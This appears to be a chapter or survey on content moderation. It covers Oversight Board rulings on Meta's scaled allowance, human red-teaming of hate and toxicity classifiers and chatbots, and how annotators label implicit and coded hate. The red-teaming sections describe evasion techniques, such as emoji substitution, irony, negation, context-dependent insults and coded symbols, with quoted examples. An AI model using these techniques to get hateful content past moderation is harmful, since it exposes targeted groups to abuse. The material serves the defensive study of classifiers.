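The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) concerns a scaled allowance, an exception to Meta's rules that covers many posts at once. In April 2022 a medical trade union in Sri Lanka asked on Facebook for donations of medicine. The country imports 85% of its medical supplies and had run out of foreign currency, and doctors were warning of a catastrophe. Meta's rules forbid users to ask for prescription drugs. They allow discussion of whether drugs are affordable, accessible or effective, but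 the union's request didn't resemble the examples in Meta's internal guidance, such as telling people with allergies which medicine to buy.

The ban is meant to encourage safety, but in a hospital without medicine it had the opposite effect. On April 27 Meta allowed requests and offers of donated drugs in Sri Lanka for two weeks. It extended the permission several times and ended it on November 10, when it judged that the shortage had eased enough for the risk of abuse to outweigh the benefits. The Board approved of the exception, although donated drugs may be out of date or badly stored.

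Meta had made similar exceptions elsewhere:

| Country | What Meta allowed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Drug donations | 9 months in 2021 |
| Cuba | Drug donations | 3 months in 2022 |
| Ukraine | Drug donations | From February 27, 2022, and still in force when Meta answered the Board |
| Myanmar | Donations of medical oxygen | 5 months |
| Afghanistan, Indonesia | Donations of medical oxygen | 1 month each |
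| India | Donations of three COVID-19 drugs | 1 month |
| Nepal | Donations of three COVID-19 drugs | 2 weeks |

Users had no way of knowing about the allowance, because the Community Standards did not mention it and people who reported such a post never learned why it stayed up. Even Meta was unsure how widely the Sri Lankan exception applied. It said that the exception might also cover posts in Sinhala from other countries, but did not mention Tamil, Sri Lanka's other official language, which many people outside the country also speak.

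### The make-up video

Meta used the allowance in the other direction against an Instagram video from January 2024. In it, an Iranian beautician does a 14-year-old girl's makeup for her wedding, while the girl explains that her father "gave her to them" after persistent requests from the groom's family. The caption advertises the salon's services for brides. The video doesn't make clear whether the girl is an actress. According to the Oversight Board's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*, the video had about 10.9 million views and 203 users reported it, but several reviewers found no violation. It was escalated in February through one of Meta's Trusted Partners, outside organizations that can report content directly to the company.

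Meta's policy on human exploitation forbids content that recruits people for forced marriages, facilitates such marriages or exploits people through them, but it does not mention content that supports them. Meta's experts thought the video only supported child marriage and so broke no rule. Meta removed it anyway because the policy's rationale is to prevent exploitation, and the user stood to profit. Meta did not record a strike, the penalty it usually puts on an account after a violation, because it had relied on the spirit of the policy.

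The Oversight Board agreed that the video should be removed, but thought it had broken the rule as written. Meta's internal guidance defines facilitation as coordinating the transport, transfer or harboring of victims. The Board found this too narrow. In its view, anyone who provides material aid, including a service such as bridal make-up, facilitates the marriage. It recommended adding this definition to the guidance so that Meta could remove similar videos without the allowance.

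### Fair notice and unforeseen cases

The Board bases its objection to the allowance on human rights law, which requires a restriction on speech to be clear and public enough for people to adjust their behavior, and to limit the discretion of those who enforce it. In the Sri Lankan case, the Board concluded that "secret, discretionary exemptions" fail this test, even though it approved of the result. It asked Meta to explain the allowance publicly, publish its criteria, list the scaled allowances of the previous three years, and tell users when a post they had reported benefited from one.

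In the Iranian case the Board added that removing a post under the allowance is more worrying than permitting one. A user who has obeyed every published rule has no way to avoid such a removal, while a user who breaks a rule and is unexpectedly spared loses nothing. The Board had accepted such a removal once before, in a case about communal violence in the Indian state of Odisha, but it now said these removals should be exceptional. Withholding the strike made the removal less unfair to the salon, but Meta did not tell the user about that either.

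Secret exceptions also do harm, though it is harder to see. A Sri Lankan pharmacist who read the ban in May 2022 and decided not to post an appeal got no benefit from an exception she had never heard of. The exception helped only people who didn't know the rule or were willing to break it.

Meta's *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka* promised a public page about the allowance by the end of 2023, with examples and the total number of scaled allowances. Meta was still working on the page when the Board decided the Iranian case in 2024. It refused to notify users, because allowances vary so much that standard messages could be confusing or wrong. It also refused to publish the full list, citing feasibility, safety and privacy. Elsewhere it argued that openness can help people evade enforcement. For example, it doesn't tell users when it withholds a strike, because they might work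 out how many violations they can commit without penalty. That may justify keeping the way Meta counts strikes secret, but it is a poor reason not to tell people that they may ask for medicine.

A broader defense of the allowance is that nobody can write rules for every situation in advance. Whoever banned requests for prescription drugs was presumably thinking of dealers, not a doctors' union in a bankrupt country. The Board partly agrees. It wrote that a company moderating on Meta's scale needs a "catch-all" to prevent clear injustices, but should consider writing a proper exception if it repeatedly uses the allowance for the same purpose. Meta has since taken a similar step by listing permission for drug donations among the measures available under its crisis protocol, which it launched after the Sri Lankan emergency began.

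Rereading a rule, as the Board did in the Iranian case, can also give it a meaning that users could not have foreseen. If Meta's reviewers and policy experts did not think that applying make-up "facilitates" a marriage, the beautician could hardly have been expected to. A definition that includes every service would also cover the florist and the photographer. The Board has also used this method inconsistently. In the Sri Lankan case it followed Meta's unpublished examples and concluded that the union's appeal fell outside the exception for discussing access to drugs, but in the Iranian case it set Meta's unpublished definition aside. If it had read "accessibility" as generously as it later read "facilitation", the union's appeal might not have needed an allowance.

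The Board's members disagreed about the alternative, which was to write a new ban on supporting child marriage. A majority thought praise for the practice helps to normalize it, but admitted that "support" would need a careful definition. A minority thought no definition could make the ban precise enough. They also saw too little evidence that such speech causes harm, and preferred labels and counter-speech.

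Even so, a revised definition is more practical than the allowance because at-scale reviewers can use it. The curtain post and the Knin cartoon reached the teams allowed to consider a policy's purpose only after the Board took up the cases, and the make-up video reached them only with outside help. By August 2026 Meta had changed its policy to say that forced marriage includes child marriage, but it was still assessing whether to broaden the definition of facilitation. Under the existing definition, a reviewer who sees a similar advertisement from another salon has to leave it up or escalate it.

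## What human red teams find that automated attacks miss

A developer can find a system's errors before users appeal its decisions by asking people, called red teamers, to write texts that will fool it. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which a "red" team attacked and a "blue" team defended. A perturbation attack needs a flagged text to start from, but a red teamer can write anything that she expects readers to understand and the classifier to miss.

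Many projects organize the work as a loop:

1. A red teamer types a text, and the current classifier immediately shows its verdict.
2. If the verdict is wrong, she has found a weakness. If it is right, she rewords the text or tries another idea.
3. Other people check the label, because a text that the classifier passed may simply be harmless.
4. The developers retrain the classifier with the new texts.
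5. The next round begins, and the red teamers have to fool the retrained classifier.

### Three rounds against a toxicity classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a BERT classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments. They asked crowd workers to write messages that the classifier would pass but that would not be OK in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers could score up to five points per round, with two tries for each point. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

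The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the third round, 83% of the workers' messages still fooled the original classifier but only 18% also fooled the retrained one, so the scores did not fall simply because the workers had run out of ideas.

The team also collected offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. Annotators who didn't know which messages were which then compared 100 of these with 100 that had fooled the classifier in the first round.

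| Property | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

The workers clearly learned to avoid swear words. One typical message mentioned "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. With samples of 100, the differences in the last three rows could be due to chance, although all three are in the same direction. The annotators did not record coded language, so the comparison can't show whether the workers used any.

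In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a friendly conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score rose to 2.89, even though the workers faced the best classifier so far. In one conversation, a speaker who was asked about cooking said they preferred to read, and the worker replied, "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is insulting only because of the line before it, so a perturbation attack that starts with a flagged text would not have produced it. When the team retrained the classifier on such replies, its F1 was 66 with the conversation as input and 59 without it.

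Retraining on the messages from the first three rounds was much more effective than retraining on the same number of ordinary offensive messages. On held-out messages from those rounds, it gave an F1 of 68, compared with 42 for retraining on ordinary offensive messages. But the classifier became worse at its original task, and its F1 on Wikipedia comments fell from 83 to 78 because more of the comments it flagged were harmless.

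### Directing annotators toward harder kinds of hate

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a larger version of the loop with 20 trained annotators, who produced 41,255 texts over about four months, 54% of them hateful. The annotators tried to get hateful texts past the model and to get harmless ones flagged. The first model was trained on 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets, but it misclassified more than half of the new texts.

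The instructions changed in each round. The last column covers only implicit hate, which the annotators did not label separately in the first round.

| Round | What annotators worked from | Texts | Texts that fooled the current model | Implicit hate that fooled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own ideas | 11,157 | 54.7% | Not recorded |
| 2 | A list of techniques | 9,996 | 34.3% | 40.1% |
| 3 | Real hateful posts | 9,950 | 27.8% | 53.8% |
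| 4 | Real posts about one assigned group | 10,152 | 27.7% | 44.5% |

In the second round, annotators were given techniques from earlier research on classifiers' weaknesses. The techniques for hateful texts included rhetorical questions and phrases with positive words such as "love". Those for harmless texts included counter-speech, swearing for emphasis, and "black" as the color of a cat. Some annotators wrote unrealistic sentences to fit their technique. Others used sentences that had fooled the model as templates and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover more groups and to raise their success rate. Vidgen and colleagues banned these templates.

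From the third round on, annotators looked for real hateful posts and had to change each one substantially before entering it. In the fourth round, each annotator also studied forums hostile to one group, such as Muslims or women, and looked for neutral discussions of the group that the model might flag.

Working from real posts led annotators to write subtler hate. Implicit hate rose from 15% of the hateful texts in the second round to 24% in the third and 29% in the fourth. Annotators also agreed less about the labels, with Krippendorff's alpha falling from 0.82 to 0.55 and then 0.52. A project that discarded every disputed text to keep its labels clean would therefore lose many of the subtle examples.

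The overall error rate halved between the first round and the last, but implicit hate remained hard for the model to classify. In the fourth round, 44.5% of it fooled the model, compared with 18.3% of threats. These rates partly reflect the skill of the annotators, who were also getting better at fooling the model.

Half the texts in the last three rounds were altered copies of other texts. Annotators changed as few words as they could to make a hateful text harmless or the reverse, for example by replacing "black people" with "the local council". Unlike the edits in a perturbation attack, these had to change the correct label, which teaches the model which words matter to the meaning.

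### Emojis

*Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) continued the project with a model trained on all four rounds. Ten annotators tried to fool it with texts containing emojis. In the first emoji round, more than 60% of the texts succeeded, compared with less than 28% of the ordinary texts tested on the previous round's model. Retraining the model on about 2,000 of the new texts lowered the success rate by 24 percentage points, but another round of retraining lowered it by only one more point.

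The team built a separate set of 3,930 short test sentences to find out what was going wrong. Perspective detected 14% of attacks such as "I hate gay people" when an emoji replaced the name of the group, compared with 98% when the name was written out. It also wrongly flagged 80% of sentences in which a friendly emoji replaced the violent one in a threat, turning the threat into support for the group. In both cases it seems to have relied on the name of the group and ignored the emoji.

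Once the annotators had exposed the weakness on emoji, one round of retraining raised F1 on their emoji texts from 0.49 to 0.77, while F1 on ordinary text stayed at about 0.84. Two further rounds brought no improvement.

Most of these emojis are easy to decode, however, because they depict what they mean, as when a gun replaces "shoot". The juice box emoji is harder because the reader has to know that it stands for Jews, and two thousand examples with guns and knives would not teach that meaning.

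### Named rules and matched red teamers

People who are free to choose how they attack a system tend to choose similar attacks. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to control this in a test of a chatbot at Google DeepMind. They counted an attack as successful when the chatbot broke a rule, not when a classifier missed something, but the same method could generate instructions for testing a classifier.

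A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by combining up to five elements: the rule to try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, a situation such as looking up information, a topic the red teamer chose, and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. Because the program varied these elements at random, the team could compare how the chatbot failed for different groups. Between them, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations in January 2024.

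After each conversation, the red teamer noted whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other, and which groups the conversation had mentioned. Two other people then rated the conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. The project kept all the ratings and explanations, so a developer could see why a conversation counted as a failure.

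The raters' reasons showed where the wording of a rule was unclear. Some raters thought a story about discrimination "promoted" it, while others thought the story only described it. They also disagreed about chatbots that listed stereotypes and then added a disclaimer. Such an answer may comply with the wording of a rule against promoting stereotypes while still spreading them. If the project had recorded only whether the attack succeeded, these disagreements would have looked like careless rating.

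Weidinger and colleagues also expected people to know best the hate and stereotypes aimed at their own group. They assigned half the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could be chance. In the ratings, however, members judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for outsiders, and they more often objected to indirect references.

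### Red teamers who know the stereotype

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited only people affected by a stereotype, 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term. The stereotype that their graduates are less capable is easy to miss because it looks like a fair judgment of merit.

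Participants spent 45 minutes trying to get ChatGPT, Gemini or another chatbot to express the stereotype. Many drew on their own experience. One private tutor had heard that parents in competitive neighborhoods wanted only graduates of prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot imagine what such a parent would say about an applicant. For each attempt, participants saved the whole conversation, marked the decisive passage, named the type of stereotype, rated the harm and explained the rating.

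Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Kim and colleagues had added "ambiguous" to an existing scale. Without it, participants would have had to put about one in six attempts in another category. The success rate is hard to compare with others because participants judged their own attempts. The study shows that people can turn experience into test cases, but it had no comparison group of outsiders, so we can't tell whether they would have found fewer.

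According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), red-teaming projects rarely have a formal way to test for coded hate speech and other harms that people know from experience. The projects also often leave out the affected communities or include them only for show.

### People and programs compared

Language models offer a third way to produce test texts. Kang and colleagues' indirect Chinese replies are a recent example. An earlier one, *ToxiGen* (2022), used GPT-3 to write about 135,000 toxic and 135,000 harmless statements about minority groups, mostly without slurs or swear words. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to write implicitly toxic replies. The five classifiers it tested missed between 58% and 97% of the replies that people had confirmed as toxic.

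| | Human red teamers | Perturbation attacks | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 41,255 texts from 20 people in four months (Vidgen and colleagues) | 936,742 texts from 25 recipes (Zhu and colleagues) | About 270,000 statements (*ToxiGen*) |
| Speed | About 5 conversations an hour per person (Weidinger and colleagues) | About 100 seed texts a minute (Zhu and colleagues) | Not reported |
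| Validity | Experts discarded 3% of first-round texts as wrong (Vidgen and colleagues) | 11% of raw texts no longer toxic (Zhu and colleagues) | 43% of replies not toxic (Wen and colleagues) |

The speeds are only a rough guide, since a conversation in *STAR* averaged 16 turns, while a perturbation attack changes a few words in a comment. Still, human attacks cost far more. Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators £16 an hour, including training and meetings, and needed experts to supervise them, whereas perturbation attacks need no writers.

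The validity figures also come from different checks. Besides discarding 3% of the first-round texts, experts relabeled or edited about another 5% after a second annotator objected. So human writers also make mistakes, but fewer than the language model did. Machine-written text can still look natural, and people could have mistaken 90% of a sample of 792 *ToxiGen* sentences for human writing.

Human red teamers' clearest advantage is novelty. They can make a harmless sentence offensive by placing it after another one, draw on their own experience, or adapt a post they read that morning. Language models can also write new implicitly toxic texts. In tests by Wen and colleagues, classifiers missed more of these than of an older collection of conversations between chatbots and crowd workers. But those workers had been trying to provoke the chatbots, not to get past a classifier, so the tests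 did not compare people and models on the same task.

A program can try every replacement on its list but nothing else. People aren't limited to a list, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) points out that manual testing is inconsistent and can overlook whole types of attack. Weidinger and colleagues compared the conversations in *STAR* with those from a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, which gave participants more freedom. The contest entries clustered around subjects such as passwords and the chatbot's own training. The instructions in *STAR* shifted the conversations toward race and gender, as intended, but did not make them resemble ordinary use. Requests for advice made up 30% of the real conversations that users had flagged as bad, but only 1% of those in *STAR*.

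Automation does best where a program can check the result. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that people who used automated methods on security puzzles succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Such a puzzle has a definite solution, such as a secret password that the chatbot reveals, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a sentence is a veiled insult. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming in general has no standard measure of success.

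It makes sense for people to find new kinds of failure and for programs to produce variations on them. The emoji project worked partly this way. Kirk and colleagues studied 3,295 tweets to learn how people used emojis to express hate, wrote 88 sentence templates by hand, and filled them with different groups and emojis to get thousands of test cases.

### What hired writers don't know

Red teamers can use coded language only if they know it. The annotators in *Learning from the Worst* were mostly British and learned about hostile forums by visiting them. They probably picked up established phrases this way, but a visitor may not notice when regular members start using a word in a new sense. Recruiting the targets of hate solves only part of the problem, because they know the insults people say to them directly, but a dog whistle may be meant to escape their notice too.

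The datasets also don't show how many coded expressions the annotators found, because Vidgen et al. and Kirk et al. labeled each hateful text by its type and target, not by whether it used one. There is therefore much better evidence that human red teams find figurative and context-dependent insults than that they find new codes.

What human red teams find goes out of date. The texts in *Learning from the Worst* date from September 2020 to January 2021 and the emoji texts from May and June 2021, so neither collection can contain codes invented since. The models the annotators fooled are also old and small by today's standards, and a text that fooled one of them may be easy for a current language model to classify. Repeating the loop keeps the material current, but a company that downloads the old dataset gets only the results of the old rounds.

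Texts that fool one model may also have little in common with real posts. *Dynabench* (2021), which introduced the platform that Kirk's team used, warns that collections of such texts can become unnatural and too dependent on the model under attack, and recommends combining them with ordinary data.

In the first round of *Learning from the Worst*, annotators relied on their own ideas, and their texts did little to improve the model's performance on the third round's texts, which drew on real posts. The original model had an F1 of 66 on those third-round texts. Adding the first round's texts to its training data raised this to only 67, and adding each text five times lowered it to 63. With the second round's texts, the model reached 77. One likely reason is that the second and third rounds both included pairs of nearly identical texts with opposite labels, while the first did not.

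The benefit of collecting texts this way may also take many rounds to appear. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared methods over 20 rounds on a different language task. Ordinary data improved the model faster at first, but texts written to fool a regularly updated model produced better results in the end. The pattern can differ for a narrow weakness, as in the emoji project, where nearly all the gain came from one round.

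### Distress

Red teamers have to think up abuse and then read it. Kim and colleagues measured the effect by giving participants questionnaires before and after the 45-minute task. Distress rose sharply, on average by slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's *d* = 1.08). Participants' view of how others regarded their group also worsened, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions, including a pounding heart and a feeling that the future might not turn out well, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

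This happened even though the team had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, let participants stop at any time, and offered a meditation break and free counseling. No participant later reported lasting distress. Many valued the work, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. The study can't show what happens to someone who does this every day for months.

Having language models write the attacks would spare people some exposure to hostile content, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites the psychological risk of that exposure as a reason to reduce human labeling too. But as long as people have to confirm that a text is harmful, they still have to read it. In *STAR*, red teamers spent 1,614 hours attacking the chatbot, and raters spent another 1,622 hours reading and judging the conversations.

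## How annotators record implied meaning and disagreement

When the meaning of a message is coded or ironic, annotators need to record more than a label. For example, a classifier missed the insult in "Reading the menu doesn't count" because it depended on the previous line of the conversation. If a dataset keeps only that reply and the label "offensive", later readers can't tell why it was offensive.

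*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) quotes a fairly mild example from posts connected with American hate groups: "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". The paper interprets the tweet as an attack on Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or, underneath, only non-white people. In the record below, the text, category and interpretation come from the paper, and the other entries are illustrative.

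| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and source | Twitter, between 2015 and 2017, from a hate group's timeline |
| Label, and the definition it rests on | Implicit hate: disparages people indirectly because of a protected characteristic |
| Span (the words that carry the hidden meaning) | "Horrors", "forced into" |
| Target | Immigrants and non-white people |
| Implied statement | Disney gives jobs to foreigners that should go to white Americans |
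| Mechanism | Irony: the writer pretends to dread something he wants |
| Context needed | The account's other tweets, which show whom the writer leaves out of "Americans" |
| Innocent reading | A complaint about Disney's employment practices |
| Individual labels | What each annotator chose before any discussion |

Developers can use the context field to judge whether a classifier that receives only the tweet could be expected to catch it. Such a classifier probably couldn't catch this one, because the innocent reading is plausible without seeing the account. The date matters because codes change. "Jogger" became a racist code in 2020, so the same sentence about a jogger might need a different label in 2021 than in 2019.

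*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators also usually don't keep track of which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it with every label. A platform that later changes one rule could then find the labels that depended on it, instead of paying people to label everything again.

### Written-out implications in *Latent Hatred*

ElSherief and colleagues collected tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups and used software to remove openly hateful ones. Three crowd workers then labeled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. At least two of the three agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. The majority label was implicit hate for 4,909 tweets and explicit hate for 933.

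The team then set out to sort the implicit tweets into six categories. Crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time, so the team trained three research assistants on seven practice batches. The assistants' agreement reached a kappa of 0.61 and was 0.55 in a check halfway through the work.

Some categories were so rare that the team added examples. Some came from other datasets, and others were likely candidates that a classifier picked and the assistants then labeled. The last column shows how often the study's best classifier misclassified tweets from each category as harmless.

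| Category | What the writer does | Tweets at first | After additions | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presents the majority as the real victims of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | Flaunts the group's power or praises hateful ideologies | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Associates a group with crime, terrorism and the like | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
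| Inferiority | Implies that a group is worth less | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | Demeans a group through sarcasm, humor or satire | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Implies harm or a loss of rights | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

The miss rates don't show that irony is easy to detect. The three categories with the lowest rates are the ones enlarged with examples picked by a classifier, and ElSherief and colleagues acknowledge that such examples may be easier for classifiers. Of 100 missed tweets they examined, 15 contained irony and 15 contained coded symbols such as triple parentheses. Another 19 depended on how two statements relate, as in "I like him and he's white".

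The best classifier separated implicit hate from harmless tweets with an F1 of 70, compared with 55 for Perspective, which had not been trained on this data. The best classifier put 64% of the hateful tweets in the right category. Detecting hateful tweets was easier than categorizing them, both for the classifier and for the crowd workers.

Two annotators also wrote the target and the implied statement for each of the 6,346 tweets, in short sentences of the form "this group does that". The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the same kind of explanation. Its answers overlapped heavily with the human ones, scoring 84 out of 100 for the target and 75 for the statement against the closer of the two human versions.

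These scores count shared words and can hide serious mistakes. One tweet predicted that white people would soon be a majority nowhere. The annotators named minorities as the target and wrote that minorities want to take over the world. GPT-2 labeled white people as the target and generated a statement that they had been driven out of the country. ElSherief and colleagues count such an answer as consistent with the human one because it describes the other side of the same idea, but it would give a moderator the wrong victim.

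### Coded first, classified later

Firoozfar and colleagues asked their annotators a different question about the TikTok and Bluesky posts: whether an expression was coded at all, regardless of whether it was hateful. After practicing on 150 other posts, two annotators worked separately through three steps:

1. They decided from the context whether the post contained a coded expression (kappa 0.852).
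2. They marked the shortest stretch of text that carried the coded meaning (0.886).
3. They assigned the expression to one or more of the 11 classes (0.789).

Annotators who start from a list of mechanisms will tend to notice only expressions that fit the list, so the list will seem to cover everything. If they first decide whether implied meaning is present, they can find expressions that fit no class. The classes still aren't neutral, as Firoozfar and colleagues concede, because their breakdown of results by class uses their own classification.

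Agreement was much higher than in *Latent Hatred*, probably in part because the question was narrower. The annotators settled their remaining disagreements face to face, which gives someone who knows a code the chance to explain it. But if a dataset stores only the agreed answers, its users can't tell which posts were disputed.

### *HateCheck* turns documented failures into tests

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used records of individual mistakes to build *HateCheck*, a set of tests that any developer can run. They read earlier research on classifiers' errors and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate. One described people who get caught by the system when they quote a hateful post to criticize it. The researchers turned that complaint into two tests, one for counter-speech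 that quotes the hate and one for counter-speech that only refers to it.

The team started with 59 candidate abilities to test and kept 29. It dropped those that required an image, another language or context beyond the text. It also dropped abilities where people disagreed about the right answer, including humor, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful texts, such as "I hate immigrants", and 11 contain harmless texts that closely resemble them, such as "I love immigrants".

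Ten trained annotators checked the sentences, with five checking each one, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.93. The team removed 22 sentences because more than one annotator disagreed with the intended label, along with all others made from the same templates, leaving 3,728 sentences.

The table shows error rates on five of the tests. Perspective and SiftNinja, another commercial service, were tested in December 2020 and January 2021. The figures for three openly available language models come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

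| Test | Correct answer | Perspective | SiftNinja | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit insults | Hateful | 15% | 100% | under 6% | 42% | 29% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 84% | 20% | 94% | 77% | 85% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 82% | 21% | 80% | 42% | 69% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | Harmless | 72% | 82% | 71% | under 23% | 48% |
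| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 96% | 4% | 37% | under 23% | 22% |

SiftNinja's good results on counter-speech and negation mean little, because it also let through 91% of the hateful sentences. Two BERT classifiers that the team trained misjudged about 70% of the counter-speech and 88% of the negated hate.

The language models handled negation much better than Perspective, but all three did worst on quoted counter-speech. They flagged people who repeated words in order to condemn them, and Facebook made the same mistake with the "two buttons" cartoon. All three models are old or small by current standards, and newer ones may do better. Researchers still use the suite on current models. For example, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) asks each model for a label and a written rationale, and compares the results when only the group's name changes.

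A good score on *HateCheck* may overstate a model's ability, since the sentences have been public for years and may be in newer models' training data. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. *HateCheck* also leaves out most of what makes coded and ironic posts difficult, because its designers wanted sentences with undisputed labels. A model could therefore get every sentence right and still misread the comment about refugees and the fence.

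Tests for coded words are hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for innocent words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. For each language, someone who knows it has to write such tests from scratch.

### The annotator's own view or a written guideline

Annotators asked whether a post is hateful can give their own opinion or apply a definition. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation. For example, many annotators would personally call "Methodism is a plague on this town" hateful, but they would have to label it as permitted under the town forum's rule, which covers only statements about people. If a project doesn't tell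 annotators which approach to take, its labels will mix the two and represent neither public opinion nor the rule.

The team gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people:

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

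Annotators who received a short definition disagreed about the same tweets as those who gave their own opinion, so they probably filled the gaps in the definition with their own views.

High agreement shows that people apply a guideline the same way, but the guideline can still be wrong. For example, the 40 or so reviewer decisions on the Knin cartoon were all the same, and the Oversight Board found them all mistaken.

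Disagreement also means different things under the two methods. If annotators who apply a guideline disagree, someone has made a mistake or the guideline is unclear, and researchers can fix either. If annotators are giving their own views, disagreement may be what researchers want to measure, although careless answers look the same. Measuring opinion properly can also take dozens or even hundreds of people per text, which is expensive. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite had 641 annotators but only 15 texts.

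For coded language, the two methods could be used in sequence. People who know a community can use their own judgment to find a new code, and adding it to a guideline then lets other annotators recognize it.

### Judging features and judging violations

A developer with a detailed rule might try to spare annotators the hardest decision, which is whether a post breaks the rule. For the town forum, annotators could answer a factual question about each of the rule's three conditions, and a program could apply the formula to their answers. Logically, this should give the same result as asking them to make the decision directly.

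Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that asking people which features an item has doesn't produce the same violation labels as asking them whether it breaks a rule. They invented four simple codes, each forbidding three features, for clothing at school or work, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. For each code, the team used 2,000 pictures or texts and had 20 people judge each item in each of two ways. One group saw no rule and only said which features were present, and a program counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, then ticked the same features as reasons.

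People who judged features produced more violation labels in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Even a small gap can reverse a majority vote. Suppose 11 of 20 people tick "obscene language" for a comment, but only 9 of 20 think it breaks a rule against obscene language. A majority vote would then label the comment a violation under the first method but not the second.

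Knowing what the question was for does not seem to explain the gap between people who saw the rule and people who judged only features. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this with a third group, who judged features but knew that the purpose was to find out whether a comment was respectful. The gap remained, and the share of comments with a statistically significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Calling a comment obscene by mistake just describes it badly, but wrongly saying that it breaks a rule may hurt the person who wrote it.

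Models trained on these labels showed the same difference. Those trained on feature labels wrongly reported more violations than those trained on violation labels when tested against people's judgments of violations. For comments, training a small language model on violation labels instead of feature labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the feature labels raised it by only 2.1%. The results for comments varied considerably between runs, and for some models the difference in accuracy was not significant on one of the statistical tests.

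Balagopalan and colleagues call the feature labels "descriptive", but they use the term differently from Röttger. Detailed guidelines about what counts as hate speech are prescriptive in Röttger's sense, but Balagopalan and colleagues would call the resulting labels descriptive unless annotators had to decide whether a post broke a content policy.

The team treats people's judgments of violations as the correct answers. This makes sense if a system is supposed to imitate those judgments, but it is less clear that a platform should want that for coded posts. People who write dog whistles rely on readers giving them the benefit of the doubt, so lenient annotators may excuse these posts. Feature labels would catch more of them but also flag more harmless posts.

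*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by learning how the features combine. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses a hateful message or merely quotes or satirizes it. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then rules, then turns the answers into a verdict. Because the tree learns from people's overall verdicts, it can pick up combinations that annotators tend to forgive, which a fixed formula can't. The system did worse than models trained directly on a dataset when tested on that dataset, but better on others. It still depends on the ten answers, so if the language model misses a code for a protected group, the tree can't recover the target.

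### When only a few annotators know the code

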